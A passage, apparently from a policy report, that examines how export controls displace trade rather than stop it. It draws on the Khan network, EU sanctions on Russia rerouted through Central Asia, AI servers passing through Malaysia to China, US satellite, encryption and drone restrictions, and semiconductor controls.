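Governments punished few of the participants. By March 2006 the IAEA had linked 30 companies in 30 countries to the network. Breivik and Toft counted about 15 people facing charges in eight countries by early 2007. Sentences in completed trials ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Pakistan pardoned Khan and prosecuted none of his colleagues.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors and to maintain effective export and transshipment controls. Previously, countries such as Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates had few clear obligations of this kind. Because the resolution applies to every state, it should reduce displacement, but Blackford points out that it does not list the goods it covers, and that nobody can verify whether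 a country's system is adequate until something has gone wrong. Many poorer countries also lack the officials to run such a system.

In May 2004 the NSG agreed that all its members should adopt "catch-all" controls, which let a government block an unlisted good if it may be meant for a weapons programme. These controls respond to buyers who choose products just below a legal limit. Germany had used one in 2003 to stop aluminium tubing on its way to North Korea. The tubing was weaker than the controlled grade, but officials concluded it was meant for centrifuge casings. A catch-all rule works only if officials have good intelligence about the buyer, and Blackford doubts that many newer supplier countries could manage this.

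Malaysia did not adopt a comprehensive export control law until 2010. Interviews with Malaysian officials suggest that political and economic benefits from the United States and a change of leadership mattered more to its adoption than concern about nuclear weapons. In the six years before the law, Iranian buyers used Malaysian companies to obtain aircraft parts and electronics. The law did not end the country's role as a hub. In 2017 UN investigators reported that a North Korean arms business had been operating from Malaysia, and AI servers have since passed through the country in suspected diversion cases. Without a count of shipments before and after 2010, it is impossible to tell whether the law reduced the traffic.

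RUSI's commentary finds no network quite like Khan's in the two decades after the seizure. His two remaining customers, Iran and North Korea, still made progress. Iran has developed at least ten centrifuge models, and an American scientist who visited a North Korean plant in 2010 saw what appeared to be about 2,000 working centrifuges. Both countries did much of their own illicit buying, as Pakistan had in the 1970s. Closing the network may have slowed them, but it also returned procurement to state buyers with long experience of evading controls. North Korea has also become a supplier, helping Syria build a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

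### The networks nobody found

Khan's network is known because intelligence agencies discovered it, and discovered networks are not a random sample. Large networks have more members who might talk, careless ones make more mistakes, and agencies look hardest at countries they already distrust. A small, careful network that supplied one country the agencies trusted might never be discovered. Known networks may therefore be larger and more careless than is typical.

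The opposite bias affects judgements of export controls. Blackford observes that failures become dramatic stories, while successes are often decisions by mid-level officials. A refused licence leaves a file, but there is no record when a government never tries to buy a centrifuge because it expects a refusal. This makes it impossible to calculate a displacement rate for Khan's trade. The sales to Iran, North Korea and Libya give part of the numerator, but nobody recorded the number of sales that controls prevented, which is the denominator.

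Even the record of the network's own dealings is incomplete. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan in person, members of the network may have destroyed records, and Albright and Hinderstein could not rule out that some parts had gone to unknown customers. The memos showing that Iraq declined Khan's offer survived largely by luck. Inspectors found them in 1995 on a farm belonging to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, after he had defected.

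## Trade records of sanctioned and dual-use goods

Nobody could count the sales in the Khan network, but ordinary trade leaves a fuller record. Customs services record the product code, value and country of each declared shipment, and most governments publish the totals. These totals omit goods that smugglers never declare, but they include many rerouted goods, because a shipment to a country outside the control looks like any other export.

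### Two signs of rerouting

The simpler sign of displacement is a third country suddenly buying more from the countries that imposed the control and selling more to the target. The other is a new gap between the exports one country records and the imports its partner records, which together are called mirror statistics.

In an invented example, country A bans sales of machine tools to its target, T, and some buyers in T turn to traders in country C. Customs services record these values, in millions of dollars:

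| Recorded trade | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| A's exports to T | 100 | 10 |
| A's exports to C | 20 | 70 |
| C's imports from A | 20 | 40 |
| C's exports to T | 5 | 25 |

A's direct sales to T fall by 90, while its sales to C rise by 50. Of those 50, 20 arrive in C, and C's sales to T also rise by 20. The other 30 leave A but never appear in C's records, so the share of A's recorded exports to C that C records as imports falls from 100% to 57%. If all 50 ended up in T, the displacement rate through C is 50 ÷ 90, or 0.56. If the 20 that arrived stayed in C, and T bought C's own products instead, the rate for A's tools is only 30 ÷ 90, or 0.33.

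Gaps also arise in honest trade:

- Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporters leave them out.
- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January and so count towards different years.
- Two customs services may give the same goods different product codes.
- Goods that pass through a free zone may be missing from one country's figures.
- An importer may record the country that made the goods, while the exporter records only their next stop.

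Researchers look for a gap that changes when the control begins, and more for controlled goods than for others. Surges also need careful interpretation, because companies may have moved production to the third country. *Transshipment Crackdowns Won't Fix the U.S.-China Trade Imbalance* (Grant-Chapman, 2026) distinguishes such moves from transshipment and disputes the White House's view that rerouting explains China's continued exports to the United States.

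### European goods lost in transit

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, Britain, the United States and their allies banned exports to Russia of a long list of goods, from microchips to luxury clothing. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan did not, and they belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between them with few checks. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, economists linked to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, studied the trade that followed in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024). The paper makes three comparisons at once: the three countries with the rest of the world, the months before the sanctions with those after, and sanctioned goods with other goods. An economic boom in Kazakhstan, for example, would tend to raise imports of both kinds of goods, so the third comparison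 removes much of its effect.

EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 25–45% more than exports of other goods. The two groups of goods had followed similar trends before the sanctions. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

Much of this trade never reached the country named on its papers. Between 2017 and 2021, the three countries' recorded imports roughly matched what European exporters recorded sending them. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and more than $2 billion of goods a year were missing from the import records. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had previously recorded between 89% and 110% of the European vehicle parts sent to them under one product code, but in 2022 they recorded 30%. The missing goods were probably sent overland through Russia and stayed there. Freight costs cannot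 explain the gap, because they make imports look larger than exports. A similar gap did not open in Europe's trade with India, as it might have if European record-keeping had changed.

Unsanctioned goods also went missing, though less often. Sanctions evasion cannot fully explain this. Many Western companies had left Russia voluntarily, so some of the missing goods may have been legal products that their makers no longer wanted to sell there.

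Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by about $5 billion, less than 10% of the fall in direct EU and British exports of such goods to Russia. The displacement rate for this route was therefore below 0.1, and *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) gives the same upper limit. But for more than 450 product lines, the extra exports to the neighbours made up for over half of the loss, and for laptops they exceeded it.

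The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023. That year, losses of dual-use goods in transit fell relative to the trend for other goods, which suggests the ban worked, though it did not stop the trade. Banks also seem to have helped, since rerouting was less common for products that buyers usually pay for with a letter of credit, a bank guarantee that requires checks on the customer. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites research showing that sanctioned Russian banks found international payments nearly impossible or very costly.

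### From Western to Chinese suppliers

Russia replaced more of its lost imports by changing suppliers than by rerouting European goods. Javorcik (2023) reports that China's exports of diesel trucks to Russia in May–August 2022 were $362 million above their 2017–21 average, while Europe's had dropped by $102 million. Dividing China's increase by Europe's drop would give a displacement rate of 3.5, but Chinese trucks may also have replaced those of other countries, and some of the growth would probably have happened without sanctions.

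The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) tracks 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs, including microchips, navigation equipment and machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) uses export records from Russia's trading partners. It found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods was down by more than half for an extended period, even though the war had increased its need for them. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

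The rise in China's share makes displacement look larger than it was, because Russia's total imports of these goods had shrunk. Suppose Russia bought goods worth 100 units before the war, 55 of them from countries that later imposed controls, and 50 units afterwards, all from other suppliers. Those suppliers' sales rose from 45 to 50, a gain of 5 against a loss of 55, so the displacement rate was about 0.09. If total imports recovered to 70, still all from other suppliers, the rate would be about 0.45. These figures are only rough illustrations, since other suppliers might have sold Russia more during a war anyway.

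Substitution also varied by product. By 2023, Chinese suppliers had replaced nearly all the static converters, a kind of power equipment, that Russia used to buy from the West. For parts for radar, transmission and display equipment, China's share doubled to 81%, but the value of its sales fell by more than half, so it gained share mainly because other suppliers left. Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group of goods that Russia now imports in larger amounts than before the controls.

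Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence of large-scale rerouting through the Eurasian customs union, apart from some network equipment. This fits Chupilkin and colleagues' estimate of less than 10%. bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes a report that sounds more pessimistic, but it claims only that exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025. The route could still be minor despite that growth.

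Missing data are a bigger worry. The United Arab Emirates, a suspected transshipment hub, publishes no product-level trade statistics, according to KSE Institute (2026). An earlier KSE study was also less encouraging, finding that Russia imported more than $22 billion of critical components in the first ten months of 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024).

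### Higher prices and longer waits

Researchers estimate prices from customs data by dividing a shipment's value by its weight or number of items. Their results depend heavily on which prices they compare.

| Comparison | Difference in price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EU exports to Russia, against the expected trend | 11% higher | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Exports to Russia from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, against the expected trend | About 70% higher | Chupilkin and colleagues |
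| What Russia pays China for war-critical goods, against what China's other customers pay | About 300% higher in 2025 | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| What Russia pays all suppliers for war-critical goods, against world prices | Less than 50% higher for most of the war | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

A 300% premium means Russia paid four times as much as China's other customers. Russia already paid a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same products or ordered in smaller quantities, so the controls don't explain the whole difference. But the premium doubled in 2023, when Chinese sales grew, and continued to rise as Russia became more dependent on China. For machine tools, it rose from a modest level before the war to close to 300% in 2025. This increase is strong evidence that Russia's lack of alternatives gave Chinese sellers more power over prices.

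The premium over world prices is much lower, partly because Russia gets some electronics from other suppliers at a discount or with little mark-up. The premium also appears to have fallen in recent months. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their price results are sensitive to the method used and do not establish causation.

Rerouted goods can also arrive late. In 2025 Russia gave its customs officers broader powers to seize poorly documented goods coming through Kazakhstan. By November, up to 10% of Russia's imports were stuck at the Kazakh border, according to importers and logistics firms cited in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Market Loses Nearly Half of Imported Parallel Goods in 2025*. Russian inspectors caused the delay, but sanctions had made Russia more dependent on the route.

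### Servers from Malaysia to China

The same method applies to AI chips, which usually travel inside servers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

This $3.2 billion gap runs in the opposite direction from the one in the Caucasus and Central Asia. The European goods appeared in export records but not in import records, while these servers appeared only in import records. This would make sense if each side's records reflect its own laws. A seller breaking US export rules has a reason to disguise a shipment leaving Malaysia, but the buyer has less to hide because reselling the chips is legal in China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes.

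Smuggling is a plausible explanation, but the totals alone do not prove it, partly because not every server contains a restricted chip. Freight costs are far too small to explain a sixfold difference. A more serious alternative is that Malaysian factories sold servers through Hong Kong, in which case China would have recorded Malaysia as the origin while Malaysia recorded Hong Kong as the destination. If so, Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong should be large enough to fill the gap. Free zones could also explain some of it.

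Malaysia's imports are even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* describes a jump in computer shipments from Taiwan in early 2025, but notes that the product codes cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Malaysia also has a legitimate use for servers. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that data-centre investment grew from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion (more than $20 billion) in the first half of 2026 alone. This growth can explain why servers entered Malaysia, but not why China recorded so many arriving from there.

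Malaysia has had an export control law since 2010, and in July 2025 it began requiring permits for high-performance US AI chips leaving or passing through the country. Importing them still requires no licence. The two-year totals cannot show whether the rule worked, because they combine about 18 months before it with less than six months after.

A smaller gap could mean less smuggling, or it could mean that sellers had obtained permits and begun declaring the same shipments. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether China's recorded imports from Malaysia had fallen and whether its imports from other countries had risen.

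Smuggling attempts continued. Malaysian officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, in a shipment declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They seized another 30 in October. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. The two shipments were worth about $25 million together, less than 1% of the gap for 2024–25. They could be most of the remaining trade or a tiny part of it.

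That October a Chinese reseller also advertised 80 advanced Nvidia servers in Malaysia for delivery to Russia through Hong Kong, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The advertisement suggests that at least one seller still expected customers to find the route credible, though it does not prove that the servers existed.

There is no good evidence yet that the permit rule moved the trade to other countries. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These shipments show that other routes existed, but not that trade through them grew after July 2025.

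### When China holds the chokepoint

China's mineral export controls provide a test of displacement with the United States as the target. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Antimony is a metal used in flame retardants, batteries and ammunition. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Over the same period, both countries became top-three buyers of Chinese antimony, though neither was in the top ten in 2023.

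Thailand and Mexico mine little antimony. Each had a single smelter, and Mexico's had reopened only that April, so local processing is unlikely to explain the whole surge. US imports of all three minerals were on course to match or exceed pre-ban levels, though at higher prices. If they did, the displacement rate was close to 1, far above the rate for European goods rerouted through Russia's neighbours.

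Antimony oxide is a standard commodity that many traders can supply. The first months of China's ban show that even a dominant producer may struggle to cut off one customer while still supplying everyone else. China suspended the ban in November 2025, so later trade figures are of limited use for judging its effects.

### Final users

Customs records show where goods are traded and, somewhat less reliably, at what price, but they rarely identify who uses the goods or why. For example, Hong Kong has replaced Western countries as Russia's source of certain microchips, though the chips may still be Western. KSE Institute (2026) cautions that public trade data cannot distinguish Chinese companies' products from Western ones sent through China. The first would be a change of supplier and the second a change of route, which call for different responses.

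Other evidence can sometimes fill this gap. KSE's earlier study examined almost 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons that Ukraine captured or destroyed. Almost all came from companies in countries that had imposed controls, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The components show who made them and what they were used for, but not when they entered Russia, so some may have been stockpiled before the sanctions.

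Product codes are also too broad to show whether a particular sale broke the rules. One code for sparkling wine covers both champagne, which the EU banned, and prosecco, which it did not. A code for servers can include machines with and without restricted chips.

Remote access is even harder to detect, because no goods cross a border. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their users. Customs figures would show the same fall in server shipments to China whether customers had started renting the same chips in Malaysia or had given up on getting them.

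## Market evidence from satellites, encryption and armed drones

Russia replaced many of its lost imports with goods from existing Chinese suppliers. A refusal to sell may also draw new suppliers into a market, or give weaker ones the sales they need to catch up. At different times the United States has restricted exports of commercial satellites, encryption and armed drones. Foreign suppliers gained ground in all three markets, but it is harder to tell how much the restrictions contributed.

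### The argument from foreign availability

Exporters often argue that a control is pointless if the buyer can get a comparable product from another country, a condition officials call foreign availability. As Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000), US officials considered foreign availability in controlling dual-use goods but not in controlling munitions, which they could block even if the buyer was sure to find another seller.

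A rival product undermines a control only if it is good enough and its maker is able and willing to supply the buyer in question. If the product was on sale before the control, the control was probably weak from the start, but if foreign companies developed it because of the control, it is a result of displacement.

The 2012 *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, by the Departments of Defense and State, applied the argument to ordinary commercial satellites and found no security benefit in controlling them more strictly than other countries did. Strict controls could do harm, because buyers would avoid American parts and the United States would then know less about what other countries were building. The departments used foreign availability as a reason to bring US rules closer to those of other suppliers, but they still wanted to refuse sales to China and other countries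 under arms embargoes.

### Satellites

The United States treated commercial satellites as munitions from 1976 until 1996, when it moved communications satellites to the looser dual-use list. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Engineers from the US manufacturers Loral and Hughes reviewed China's investigation without a licence, and a congressional committee concluded that US satellite makers had passed on missile design information. In March 1999 Congress returned satellites to the munitions list and so to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also covered any foreign satellite that contained an American part.

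Chinese satellite operators switched to suppliers outside the US. According to The Space Review's 2006 article *The effects of export control on the space industry*, no Chinese operator had bought a satellite covered by the US rules since 1999, and European and Israeli makers had won more than six Chinese orders. The displacement rate for these customers was probably close to 1, since they seem to have bought elsewhere whatever they would have bought from American companies.

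Some friendly customers also switched suppliers. In 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that officials denied less than 1% of ITAR licence applications between 2003 and 2006. Yet companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because licences took so long. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to give high estimates, but the low denial rate suggests that delay and uncertainty can displace trade that a government would have approved.

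Campaigners for reform relied most on the fall in the US share of the world market, which the laboratory measured in several ways.

| US share of | Before the rule | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

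An unusual boom explains part of the decline in the US share. In the late 1990s Iridium, Globalstar and others launched large groups of small satellites into low orbits. US companies built most of them, so the US share was bound to fall when the launches ended. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, give a better comparison because the boom did not affect them. The US share of these satellites fell by 10 percentage points, about half the fall for all communications satellites.

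Even 10 points is probably too high an estimate of the rule's effect. A satellite usually reaches orbit two or three years after it is ordered, so customers had already ordered most of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 when the rule changed. Six of the 10 points were lost in those years.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, adds that the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s hit US companies hard, and that Europe and China had their own reasons to build space industries. The US share of revenue was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. This is strong evidence against permanent damage, but the revenue figures include government satellites, so higher American military spending could raise the US share even if US companies won back no foreign customers. The same problem affects the earlier fall from 63% to 42%.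 American companies clearly lost their Chinese orders and some others because of the rule, but it probably caused only a small part of the fall in market share.

European companies also tried to do without American parts. France's Alcatel began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and its market share doubled from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. The new satellite can't explain revenue growth in that period, because companies record revenue at launch and the first one flew in April 2005. A manager at Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite equipment, told Satellite Today (*ITAR*, 2008) that the company had reduced its dependence on the US supply chain because of licensing delays.

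Removing American parts completely proved harder. Hoffner reports that a State Department investigation found some in the best-selling "ITAR-free" model, and that their American suppliers had failed to get licences. By 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the product. Customers could easily replace an American satellite builder, but European builders still depended on some American components.

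In a defence law for 2013, Congress allowed the president to loosen the export rules for satellites, and most of the changes took effect on 10 November 2014. They mainly helped trade with allies. In 2011 the Defense Department had reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 close partners and approved 95.7% of them without conditions, so the old system delayed many sales but stopped very few. The ban on exports to China stayed, and it covered even a European satellite with one specially designed American connector. Hoffner argues that the reform changed little because China had been the main market for "ITAR-free" satellites.

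### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every possibility. In 1992 the US government agreed to quickly approve exports of encryption products with keys no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer could crack a 40-bit key in about a month. Cracking a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as much work.

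Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, searched the web, trade magazines and earlier surveys for foreign alternatives to American encryption products, and posted requests for information on specialist mailing lists. They found 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits. The team judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones.

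Some foreign companies owed part of their success to the US rules. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. A presidential advisory committee, whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, said Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market.

Part of the survey's funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group with a stake in the debate that took part in industry's talks with the government over the rules. The survey also counted products rather than sales, so a program with ten users counted as much as one with ten million. A joint government study in 1996 had found that US software still dominated world markets. The foreign industry would have grown even without the controls, because the internet was creating new demand for encryption everywhere.

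Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, write that the 1999 survey showed export restrictions had done nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. A count of foreign products cannot show that, because it doesn't measure how many more people would have had strong encryption without the rules. Their own survey found 546 foreign products, fewer than in 1999, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Few of the old products were still on the list and the two searches may not be comparable, so the drop is only weak evidence that foreign companies lost ground after the United States relaxed its rules.

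Encryption is a poor chokepoint because it needs no rare material or special factory. Researchers had published the main algorithms, some of which came from Switzerland and Canada, and any competent programmer could turn them into software. Once a program exists, another copy costs almost nothing. In the two-source model, this means the elasticity of supply grows without limit, which pushes the displacement rate towards 100%. Publication was also hard to stop by law. After the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a strong email encryption program, a grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, and the government did not challenge it.

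*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that the encryption controls failed. But Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, write that the controls were "remarkably effective" at limiting the use of encryption, even inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere was expensive, and showed foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product, so companies tended to leave strong encryption out of both versions. This resembles a diffusion of benefits, though only from the intelligence agencies' point of view.

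Those agencies could gain even if determined users bought foreign products. Their equipment had a fraction of a second to select a message for recording, and encrypted messages stood out when few people used encryption. Someone who switched to a strong foreign product might therefore have become more conspicuous. The chokepoint was the small number of American companies whose browsers and operating systems most people used. Squeezing it restricted the encryption people had by default much more than the encryption they could get if they tried.

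In 1996 President Clinton exempted encryption from the usual legal tests of foreign availability. He said in the order that exports could do harm even if comparable products existed abroad, and that the relevant facts were too sensitive to disclose. Both claims may have been true, but outsiders could not check them without those facts.

The government gave way in January 2000, when it allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review. That October it relaxed the rules further for the European Union and eight other countries, to match a change in EU rules. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the controls had still been achieving their purpose, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The bureau was judging its own policy, but its reasoning fits Diffie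 and Landau's account. Online commerce had made the controls much more costly, so the relaxation does not prove that they had stopped working.

### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary 1987 agreement to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers systems that can carry more than 500 kg over more than 300 km, including large drones. The United States therefore sold very few armed drones. China is not a member but says it follows the guidelines, and it describes its export models as falling just below the strictest category.

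Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, being a democracy made no significant difference to whether a country pursued them. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, which they attribute to China's entry into the export market. In a 2020 essay, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, the same researchers counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, while the United States exported to only one country.

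The change among non-democracies is good evidence that China's entry mattered, because cheaper technology alone should have helped democracies as well. The main rival explanation is that demand grew faster in non-democracies, several of which were fighting wars or insurgencies after 2011. The study accounted for security threats such as terrorism, which partly answers this objection. But only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, so there are few earlier cases for comparison.

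It is less clear how many of China's sales resulted from US restrictions. A country that bought Chinese drones because they were cheaper might have done so even if American ones had been available. US restrictions therefore pushed at most these 11 buyers towards China in those years. *Proliferated Drones*, a project of the American think tank CNAS, argues that US restraint did not significantly slow the spread of drones, because buyers could turn to China or Israel. That may be true of the 2010s, but we can infer little from it about the years before China began exporting.

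China also attached fewer conditions to its sales. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) explains that the United States requires buyers to obey international law and additional American restrictions, and can cut off spare parts and ammunition if they don't. China does not restrict use in this way. This is the clearest case here of sales of a dual-use technology shifting to a less careful supplier.

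Evidence about how buyers used the drones is much weaker. Horowitz and colleagues list strikes by Nigeria against Boko Haram, by Iraq against Islamic State, and by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in Yemen and Libya. The list shows that buyers used armed drones in war, but not that they used them more recklessly than they would have used American ones. Not all the drones in these conflicts were Chinese, and Turkey supplied drones that helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (2025) that drones make civil wars longer and deadlier. If they are right, the spread of drones does harm regardless of who sells them. Researchers could test whether American conditions reduce that harm by comparing how the same air force used American aircraft and Chinese drones against similar targets.

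The United States has since loosened its rules. CNAS recommended in 2017 that Washington treat drones more like ordinary aircraft. The Trump administration eased the export process in 2018, and in 2020 it reinterpreted the MTCR so that drones with a top speed below 800 km/h no longer fell under the strictest limits. In 2025 it began to review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of fighter jets. These changes could help test the displacement claim, because buyers that turned to China only for lack of an American option should start to return. But Turkey and others now sell armed drones too, so China could lose customers for other reasons.

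### Rivals, time and allies

| Case | Capable rivals | Time to find or copy a substitute | Allied participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Two large European makers and several smaller ones | Almost none for a whole satellite, but years for one without US parts | Allies had looser rules and sold to China |
| Encryption | Hundreds of companies | Almost none | Allies had controls, but the EU ended them for trade between its members in 2000 |
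| Armed drones | Israel and China, later Turkey | Years, until China began exporting | Many allies joined the MTCR, but China and Israel did not |

Whether a rival is willing and able to meet the buyer's needs matters more than how many rivals there are. China wanted only a few satellites, so two European makers were enough. Replacing thousands of American satellites at short notice would have been harder for them, which is one reason a small market share can be misleading.

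Allied participation in export controls could have made the biggest difference for satellites. European governments could have refused the Chinese orders but treated them as ordinary trade. A joint refusal would probably have delayed China, though not indefinitely, since it was already developing its own communications satellite, which it later sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. For armed drones, agreement among allies was not enough, because a rival state could also make them.

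The cases also differ in who took over the sales. Chinese satellite operators moved to companies in Europe and Israel, whose governments had their own export controls, while drone buyers moved to a supplier that set no conditions on use.

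## Firm and production studies of semiconductor controls

Chinese satellite operators bought from Europe when American companies could no longer sell to them. Chinese AI companies could not replace the best American chips in the same way, because no other country sold anything comparable. Some smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. Others bought Chinese chips, which often contained foreign parts, or found ways to train AI models with less compute.

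### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with memory, which stores the data. Nvidia and Huawei design their own chips but have relied on other companies to make them. Nvidia uses TSMC, and Huawei increasingly uses SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Lithography machines print the circuits on a silicon wafer, which the factory cuts into pieces called dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies.

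The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced lithography machines to China. SMIC therefore makes its best chips with an older type of machine and prints some layers in several passes, which takes longer and costs more. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

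### Controls from 2019 to 2026

The United States began by restricting individual Chinese companies and later restricted whole categories of chips and equipment.

| Date | US action |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Puts Huawei on the Entity List |
| 2020 | Extends the Huawei rule to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, and adds SMIC to the list in December |
| October 2022 | Requires licences to send China advanced AI chips and equipment for making them |
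| October 2023 | Tightens the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall below them |
| December 2024 | Restricts HBM |
| January–May 2025 | Issues a worldwide rule on AI chips, the AI Diffusion Framework, then rescinds it |
| April–August 2025 | Blocks sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then allows them again |
| January 2026 | Starts to consider licences for some older AI chips case by case, and puts a 25% tariff on them |
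| November 2026 | Extends licensing to chips abroad that serve Chinese customers on a large scale |

Before January 2026, officials refused licences for the older chips by default. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that the new policy still requires independent testing in the United States and checks on the buyer. These rules are part of a wider expansion of export controls. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026) finds that the share of US exports subject to them doubled between 2010 and 2024.

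### Losses for American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to American suppliers after the US government restricted their Chinese customers. Most of these suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery. The study compared them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no restricted customers.

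The affected suppliers cut back even where the law did not require it. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones in China. They may have feared that these customers would resell goods to restricted companies or be listed themselves. As with the banks that dropped Iran, this diffusion of benefits may have reduced lawful trade.

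Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they had lost. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, though investment did not fall significantly. In the 20 days after a listing, their shares lost 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was $130 billion.

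The revenue and employment figures may overstate the average loss because they leave out 17 of the 156 affected suppliers. For those 17, a customer's first listing hurt the share price less than a later listing did. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but less precise results when they include these suppliers.

Lost sales could weaken American companies' ability to stay ahead, but a contributor to *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the American think tank CSIS, argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. There is some evidence of displacement on that measure. Revenue rose after the listings at non-American companies that already supplied the restricted Chinese firms, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. The figures cover each supplier's total revenue, so they do not show how much of the increase came from the restricted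 firms. But ASML sold more lithography machines to such firms for several years before the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

### Chinese companies after a listing

Restricted Chinese companies replaced American suppliers mainly with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. This suggests a displacement rate near 1 for business relationships, but not for what the companies obtained, because a small local workshop counts the same as the world's best equipment maker.

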